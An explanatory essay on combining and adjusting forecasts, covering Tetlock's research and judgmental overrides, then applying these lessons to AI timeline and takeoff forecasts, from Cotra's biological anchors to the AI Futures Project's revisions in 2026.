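### Foxes, hedgehogs and trained forecasters

Muehlhauser's evidence that good forecasters combine outside views came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts, according to a Long Now Foundation summary (2007). For each question, the experts rated the likelihood of three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election (Jason Collins, *Expert Political judgment*).

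Tetlock divided the experts into hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who know many small things and combine information that may conflict. Collins reports in a review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, that the foxes had better calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and they discriminate well if they give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

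The foxes' advantage fits Muehlhauser's advice but doesn't show that following it improves forecasts. Foxes also changed their minds faster, were more likely to remember their mistakes, and were better at seeing the case for other outcomes. Any of these habits could explain their advantage, and experts weren't randomly assigned to be foxes. Simple formulas that projected the recent past forward beat the experts, and more sophisticated statistical models beat them by a wide margin. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) rejects the common reading of the book that experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, but agrees that experts had trouble beating base rates and did little better in their own field than specialists from other fields.

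Better evidence came from the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led. It competed in forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency ran between 2011 and 2015. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project beat the simple average of the crowd by training its forecasters, putting them in teams, grouping the best ones together, and refining the formula that combined their forecasts. This suggests that a team with hundreds of resolved questions can improve on equal weights, although doing so is hard.

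Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested the training separately. They randomly assigned volunteers to no training or less than an hour of it, then had them forecast events such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a given date. Volunteers chose which of each year's 100 to 150 questions to answer.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities a person gave and what happened. If someone gives a 70% chance to an event that then happens, the score is (1 − 0.7)² for the event plus (0 − 0.3)² for its not happening, or 0.18. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast that gives 100% to the wrong outcome scores 2, and answering 50% to a yes-or-no question always scores 0.5.

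| Year and training | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12, probability training | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2011–12, scenario training | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2012–13, both together | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14, revised training | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15, revised training | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The gains are consistent but modest. On yes-or-no questions, lowering the Brier score from 0.42 to 0.38 is like always assigning the right answer a probability of 56% instead of 54%. The results come from people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year, so they may not apply to those who lost interest.

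Of the evidence here, the first year's results come closest to answering the commenter. Probability training taught people to use reference classes (which the researchers called "comparison classes"), average several estimates, look for statistical models and watch for common biases. Scenario training taught them to question assumptions, identify the main causes, and imagine the best and worst cases. The two did equally well, although probability training is mostly an outside view and scenario training is much closer to an inside view. This is surprising because scenario exercises had failed in Tetlock's earlier research. According to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, hedgehogs had dismissed any scenario that didn't fit their favourite model. But both kinds of training covered biases, and perhaps any lesson that makes people stop and think would have helped.

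In the fourth year, Chang and colleagues asked trained forecasters to tick which of ten principles they had used to explain each forecast. Forecasts whose explanations cited comparison classes were the most accurate. Adjusted for question difficulty, their average score was 0.17, compared with 0.37 when trained forecasters cited no principle and 0.49 when untrained forecasters gave explanations. (Lower is better, but these adjusted scores are on a different scale from the ones in the table.) Forecasts whose explanations cited mathematical models also did well, at 0.26. Those citing "adjust and update" scored 0.44, and use of that principle had no detectable link with accuracy once the analysis allowed for the other principles.

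The last result is only weak evidence against Muehlhauser's second step. The principle was about revising a forecast as news arrives, whereas he had in mind correcting a combined forecast for something the models missed. People also chose which principles to cite, so the better forecasters may simply have liked comparison classes. Trained forecasters also revised more, making 4.27 forecasts per question in the third year, compared with 1.90 for the untrained group. According to the analysis, part of that year's gain came from this extra practice.

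Chang and colleagues also show how US intelligence analysts might have used several reference classes before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Fewer than 4% of countries had nuclear weapons. About 13% had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, as did about 17% of countries in the Middle East. Analysts nevertheless reported with high confidence that Iraq had active weapons programmes, and the researchers found no record that the analysts had considered any base rate. To raise the probability from 17% to 95%, an analyst would have needed evidence that was 95 times as likely if Iraq had such weapons as if it didn't.

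An analyst could reasonably have objected that Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and that countries with such a history belong in a separate reference class with a much higher base rate. But to make that argument, the analysts would have had to say how much of their confidence came from Iraq's past and how much from new evidence, which turned out to be poor.

Combining also helps AI systems that make forecasts. *AIA Forecaster*, a 2025 technical report from the investment firm Bridgewater, describes a system in which several AI agents research a question separately and a supervising agent reconciles their answers. On questions from heavily traded prediction markets, the system was less accurate than the market price, but combining the two was more accurate than using the price alone. As with Bates and Granger's straight-line trend, the worse forecast was still worth including because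 it contained information the better one lacked.

### When to override a formula

Research on adjustment goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared clinicians' judgments with those of simple formulas. Clemen describes later work in which researchers fitted a formula that predicted an expert's past judgments from the facts the expert had seen. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the expert. It used no information the expert lacked, but it applied the same rule every time. The expert's departures from that rule must therefore have been mostly noise, even though each one presumably seemed justified.

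Meehl allowed for an exception that psychologists now call the "broken leg". Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight because he goes every week, but someone learns that he has just broken his leg. That person should ignore the formula, because broken legs are too rare to have appeared in its data, the injury is easy to check, and its effect on his plans is obvious.

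Muehlhauser's miracle fruit example is convincing because the fruit is a broken leg in this sense. But people find such exceptions too readily, and a forecaster who adjusts for a vague feeling that a case is special will feel just as justified as one who has clear evidence that it is.

Armstrong describes a small study, published by Weinberg in 1986, of attendance forecasts for 15 performing-arts events. A statistical model was off by 31.2% on average. The events' managers, who saw the model's forecasts and then used their own judgment, were off by 34.8%. Averaging the model's forecast with the manager's reduced the error to 28.9%. The managers evidently knew something useful, since including their forecasts improved on the model, but they adjusted the model's forecasts too much. Averaging the two forecasts has the same effect as halving every adjustment.

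In *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (2009), Robert Fildes and colleagues examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies, where staff routinely adjust the sales forecasts that software produces. In three of the four companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that staff were too optimistic about sales.

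The broken-leg rule would predict this pattern. Staff presumably made large changes when they knew something definite, such as that a big customer had left, and small ones when they just felt that a number looked wrong. The difference between upward and downward changes also resembles the planning fallacy, because people adjusting a forecast draw on their inside view, which tends to be optimistic.

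Overrides have a worse record in criminal justice, where psychologists estimate whether an offender will reoffend using actuarial scores, which are calculated from facts such as age and past convictions. In a 2009 review of research on sexual offenders, Karl Hanson and Kelly Morton-Bourgon found that when evaluators changed these scores using their professional judgment, the changed scores predicted reoffending less well than the originals, though few studies had tested this. A likely reason is that evaluators seldom have a fact as decisive as a lost customer, and they may wait years to find out whether they were right, if they ever do.

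### One-off questions about the distant future

Nearly all of this evidence comes from thousands of similar cases and from questions that could be scored within months or a few years. Forecasts of advanced AI concern something that has never happened and may be decades away. The closest evidence on long horizons comes from the 2023 paper by Tetlock and colleagues, who credit Muehlhauser with prodding them to write it. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked experts and generalists for some forecasts 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and by 2022 these could be scored.

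Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy fell faster with time on topics where expertise did not help even with short-range forecasts. The researchers acknowledge small samples, a rushed schedule and a flawed probability scale. They also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Each subject had to be one where between 5% and 25% of cases would change over 25 years, so a base rate was a useful starting point. Forecasters could also compare many countries, whereas there is only one arrival of machine intelligence to forecast.

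One of the paper's points about arithmetic still applies. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, independently of other years, its chance over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Adding the yearly chances would wrongly give 100%, and averaging them would give 1%. A forecaster who combines a yearly rate from one reference class with a chance by some date from another has to convert them to the same period first. For instance, a rate of 2% a year becomes about 40% over 25 years. The conversion assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, which is doubtful for a technology that people are working hard to build.

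Combining is easier to justify for AI than adjusting. An equal-weight average needs no track record, and in Armstrong's studies the gains from combining were generally larger at longer horizons and where forecasters disagreed. But nobody can use the outcomes of past forecasts of machine intelligence to check whether the reference classes share an error.

Adjustment is harder. Yudkowsky's argument against extending Moore's law past the arrival of faster minds has the form of a broken-leg argument, because it relies on a change that the data could not contain. But nobody had seen what happens to technological progress when machines do the research, whereas the effects of a broken leg are familiar. A forecaster in 2013 could therefore know that the trend might break without knowing how much to adjust for it. Weinberg's managers would have forecast better if they had adjusted half as much as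 they wanted to, but their forecasts of ticket sales for 15 events are weak evidence for using the same fraction for AI.

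## Combination and adjustment in forecasts of AI timelines and takeoff, 2013 to 2026

One reader of *Model Combination and Adjustment* immediately tried to apply it to AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. The reader knew of only two outside views that led to a date. Kurzweil treated AI as one particular technology, while Hanson used growth modes and treated it as a change in the whole economy. The reader preferred Hanson's view because it matched the scale of the event, and because the growth trend in computing went back only to about 1940 and might stop. The reader proposed giving three quarters of the weight to Hanson's reasoning and one quarter to current trends, including trends outside hardware, but didn't know how to do the part based on current trends and asked whether anyone had done better.

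Weighting and averaging the views is easy once each one gives a probability. But a trend in chip speed doesn't imply a date for machine intelligence until someone specifies what speed corresponds to it. Later forecasters put much of their effort into finding that speed.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI. Her report made five guesses, or "anchors". One started from the computing capacity of the human brain, and another from all the computation done by animal brains over evolutionary history. She took a weighted average and estimated that AI companies would have that much *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it) around 2050.

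That date no longer looks plausible, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on the blog Astral Codex Ten (2026). Scott Alexander, who wrote the post and helped write the AI 2027 scenario, finds the large error in Cotra's estimate of how fast effective compute would grow. She expected it to multiply by about 3.6 a year, and it actually multiplied by 10.7. He doesn't blame the anchors, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out, and keeping only the one he finds most plausible would barely change the forecast.

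An error in the growth estimate mattered much more than an error in the anchor. The gap in Cotra's forecast was a factor of about a trillion, which takes about 22 years to close at a constant 3.6-fold a year and less than 12 at 10.7-fold. An anchor that is ten times too high delays the date by only one or two years. Cotra had five opinions about the anchor, but all five forecasts used the same growth estimate, so averaging them could not reduce the error in that estimate.

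Most of that error came from algorithmic progress, the part Cotra said she had spent the least time on. Her main source was a study in which the computation needed for a fixed image-recognition task halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She judged that progress towards transformative AI would be slower, partly because researchers could not optimise for it directly, and ended up near 30% a year. The actual figure was about 200%. Her reason for adjusting was sensible, but the adjustment made her estimate worse, although 68% would also have been far too low. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research later criticised the report for treating such quantities as single values instead of ranges. The use of single values helps explain why the report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

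Yudkowsky had objected to the whole method because he didn't trust the anchors and expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. He argued that if the existing approach would only succeed in the 2050s, people would probably find a better one first. He was right that 2050 was too late, but Astral Codex Ten concludes that no such shift has occurred, though progress did speed up around 2024 when models began to use more computation for each answer.

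Alexander can't tell whether averaging the anchors worked as intended or was lucky. The fact that two extreme guesses cancelled out is poor evidence that it worked, because guesses that offset each other add nothing to the plausible one in the middle.

### Kokotajlo's case against the words

Daniel Kokotajlo complained in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), among other things, that people called Cotra's model both an outside view and an inside view, and he recommended giving up both terms. He listed what people meant by each, based on what he admits was a fuzzy memory of hundreds of conversations. "Outside view" covered reference classes, extrapolated trends, averages of several methods, corrections for bias, deference to a large group, gut-feeling priors, and the sense that something sounds too weird to be true. "Inside view" covered detailed causal models, any model at all, deference to a few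 trusted people, subject expertise, and intuitions from imagining a scenario closely. An extrapolated trend also counted as an inside view if someone gave a reason for choosing it.

Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" still involved reference classes. His complaint, which doesn't depend on that figure, was that people were treating the experiments on students and shoppers, which supported reference classes, as support for methods nobody had tested. When he asked what people meant by "on the outside view", they sometimes described a real reference class with a data set, such as the four that the researcher Tom Davidson used for transformative AI, and sometimes meant only that the idea sounded strange.

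Kokotajlo also rejected a recipe that many people attributed to Tetlock, in which a forecaster uses some outside views, adds inside views if she feels expert enough, and takes a weighted sum with weights chosen by intuition. He had sometimes followed it himself, but he denied that it was Tetlock's advice or the lesson of the forecasting tournaments. He is mostly right, since the tournament forecasters had feedback from resolved questions, which nobody forecasting AI timelines has. Muehlhauser's procedure is close to this recipe, so the tournaments don't directly support it either.

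Muehlhauser only wanted people to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". That helps when someone is too attached to one reference class, but not when their outside view is a gut feeling, because "an outside view says this is unlikely" is just as vague. With Kokotajlo's replacement terms, such as "analogy", "trend extrapolation", "deference" and "wild guess", the speaker has to say which method they used. Kokotajlo did not object to the methods themselves, and his list of approved phrases includes giving a compelling model only 50% weight in order to "stay foxy".

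One critic replied that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", and that this is no reason to abandon those words. To "taboo" a word originally meant to set it aside for a while to check one's thinking, so the critic wanted Kokotajlo to recommend only that people consider being more specific. Kokotajlo called this sensible but stood by the stronger version. Another reader kept using both terms because the first list mostly involves looking for patterns and the second mostly involves looking for mechanisms. This distinction seems fair, as long as nobody assumes the first list is the scientific one. Yudkowsky predicted that people would relabel whatever they were doing as "reference class forecasting", which is a problem for any reform of vocabulary.

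The post opens with a remark about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Someone had told Kokotajlo that because nobody has ever seen a takeoff, any attempt to understand one must use the outside view. He thought this was backwards, since the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs to compare. He is right that the lack of past cases weakens reference classes, but it also weakens causal models, because nobody can check them against a takeoff.

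### A causal model with adjustments

Kokotajlo now works on such a model at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. The group released its *AI Futures Model* in December 2025. The model starts from the *time horizon* of AI systems, which is the length of coding task they can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. The time horizon data come from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The forecasters extrapolate the trend in time horizons and guess what time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can replace an AI company's whole coding staff. They then allow for slower growth in computing power, for AI speeding up its own development, and for the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon comes faster than the last.

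After the AC, the model tracks "research taste", meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. The next milestone is an AI that matches the best human researchers, and the last is superintelligence. The forecasters give each parameter a range and run many simulations with values drawn from those ranges, so they don't need to make thousands of separate guesses.

The forecasters do not take the results as their final view. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the model, changed his as follows.

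| Lifland's forecast, December 2025 | Model | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Median date for an Automated Coder | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| 90th percentile for an Automated Coder | 2062 | 2085 |
| Superintelligence within one year of it | 26% | 30% |
| Superintelligence within three years of it | 43% | 60% |

He moved the AC later mainly because the model probably had flaws he didn't know about, and partly because it left out possible shortages of training data. He forecast a faster takeoff than the model did because it also left out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, and because companies with plenty of AI labour could shift to research that needs less computing power. Going from 43% to 60% is equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 2.

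The takeoff adjustment is the kind Muehlhauser recommended, because it is based on specific mechanisms that the model lacks. The timelines adjustment is closer to the reverse of his procedure, because Lifland took a detailed causal model and corrected it with a general expectation that such models go wrong. Kokotajlo had criticised this sort of correction in 2021, arguing that people choose its size by intuition and often ignore biases in the other direction. Lifland did consider the other direction for takeoff. He thought unknown flaws were also a reason to expect slower progress there, but that other considerations outweighed them.

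Lifland trusted the correction because he thought an earlier one had worked. His group's previous model had implied December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone, but he had said 2030, and by the end of 2025 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. The milestone had not yet arrived, so he was comparing his old adjustment with his own newer beliefs, which is a much weaker test than comparing it with an outcome.

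Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the range on both sides. He felt intuitively that the AC was less than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model. He also gave some weight to extrapolating AI companies' revenue until it makes up most of the world economy, which implied a date in the early 2030s. For takeoff, he considered the model the best available but trusted it less than he did for timelines, because so few people had studied the subject.

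### A simpler rival

Thomas Kwa of METR thought the model was too complicated. It has 33 parameters, and one of them, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the AC from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's alternative, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons at all. The fraction $f$ of AI research tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve:

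$$f = \sigma\big(v(\log CS - \log E)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $C$ is computing power and $S$ is software efficiency, so $CS$ is effective compute. $E$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and $v$ sets how quickly automation increases as AI improves. People do the remaining tasks, so labour speeds up by a factor of $1/(1-f)$, which is 2 when AI can do half the tasks and 100 when it can do 99%. Faster labour raises $S$, which raises $f$ again.

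The median date for 99% automation is late 2032. Kwa assumed that $1/v$ lies between 1.5 and 4.2. Going from 50% to 99% automation requires about 1,000 times more effective compute at the low value and about 240 million times more at the high value. In this model, effective compute grows about 13-fold a year at the start of 2026. If that rate stayed constant, the step would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years, so the timing still depends heavily on the uncertain value of $1/v$.

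Kwa built the model in about 15 hours, took its values from other timelines models and from asking around, and put little weight on the exact date. Its forecast agrees with the AI Futures Model's forecast of the early 2030s, which is reassuring because it shows that removing the extra 25 parameters didn't change the result much. The two forecasts aren't independent, though, because Kwa started from the AI Futures Model and borrowed many of its assumptions.

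### Three methods in one mixture

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved a long way in 2026.

| Median date for an Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | mid-2032 | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland attributed most of the first change to faster growth in time horizons. (This update gives Lifland's earlier median as early 2032 instead of mid-2032.) Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That model's measured time horizon was already part of the faster trend, so the same model made his forecast earlier in two ways. This isn't necessarily double counting, because the trend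 and the required level are separate questions.

By August the group had also come to distrust time horizons, partly because nobody knew which time horizon would correspond to an AC. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two methods. Their favourite used *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In the simple version, uplift minus one doubles at a fixed interval. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the doubling time was five months, and that an AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the arrival of an AC in May 2028.

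The starting value is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported about 4 in an internal survey. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, a starting value of 1.04 would give spring 2030 and 4 would give September 2027.

For the remaining method, the forecasters fitted a curve relating the leading AI developer's annual revenue to a general index of AI capabilities, then guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first built an AC. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but they expected this to slow and assumed five- to sevenfold growth.

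Each forecaster weighted the three methods, giving uplift the most weight, and the model mixed the resulting distributions. The reader in 2013 had wanted to do this. Each forecaster then adjusted the mixture. Kokotajlo moved it one month earlier because events seemed to be unfolding at about 75% of the speed in AI 2027, which implied an AC in mid-2027. Lifland again moved it later to account for unknown flaws and data shortages. Halstead thought a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 was too confident and reduced it to 60%.

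Halstead's takeoff adjustments are easier for others to check because he wrote them as rules. For example, he made takeoff last at least six months in a quarter of the simulations, to allow for unavoidable steps that the model left out.

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods "independently" gave basically the same answer, and became slightly more confident as a result. He had guessed the parameters without working out what dates they implied, which is better than choosing them to match. But he made all the guesses himself, and he set the doubling time at five months partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher. The AI Futures Project concedes in a footnote that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift parameters.

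The three methods also share most of their calculation. Each gives its own estimate of how much effective compute an AC requires, and the same model then projects when that much will exist. Cotra's anchors also had this structure, and the error in her forecast was in the shared part. Agreement between the three methods is therefore some evidence about how much effective compute an AC requires, but almost none about the growth of AI capabilities.

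### The November revision

A test of the shared part came within three months. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

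The group now used several methods to forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher, the milestone after the AC, at which AI can replace all of a company's human researchers.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported uplift | mid-2028 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
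| Trend in uplift gained per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| A simplified model by Davidson | some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

All the forecasters concluded that this milestone would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

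The agreement has the same weakness as before, because most of these methods rely on METR's estimate, Anthropic's own figures or self-reported uplift. An error in judging the current acceleration would therefore affect several of them at once. The earliest date also comes from an odd procedure. The model gave less than a 4% chance to something that then seems to have happened, so the simulations that got it right may have done so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in the model but reached no firm conclusions, and they published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent.

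If the November forecast is right, Lifland's adjustments for unknown flaws made his timelines worse. An AI that can replace every researcher in 2027 can presumably also write the code, so the old model's date of December 2028 would be closer to the truth than his 2030. The flaws were real, but he had no good way to know whether correcting for them should make the date later.

Caution of this kind was common. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months, so correcting their forecasts for hype should have meant multiplying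 their waiting times by at most three.
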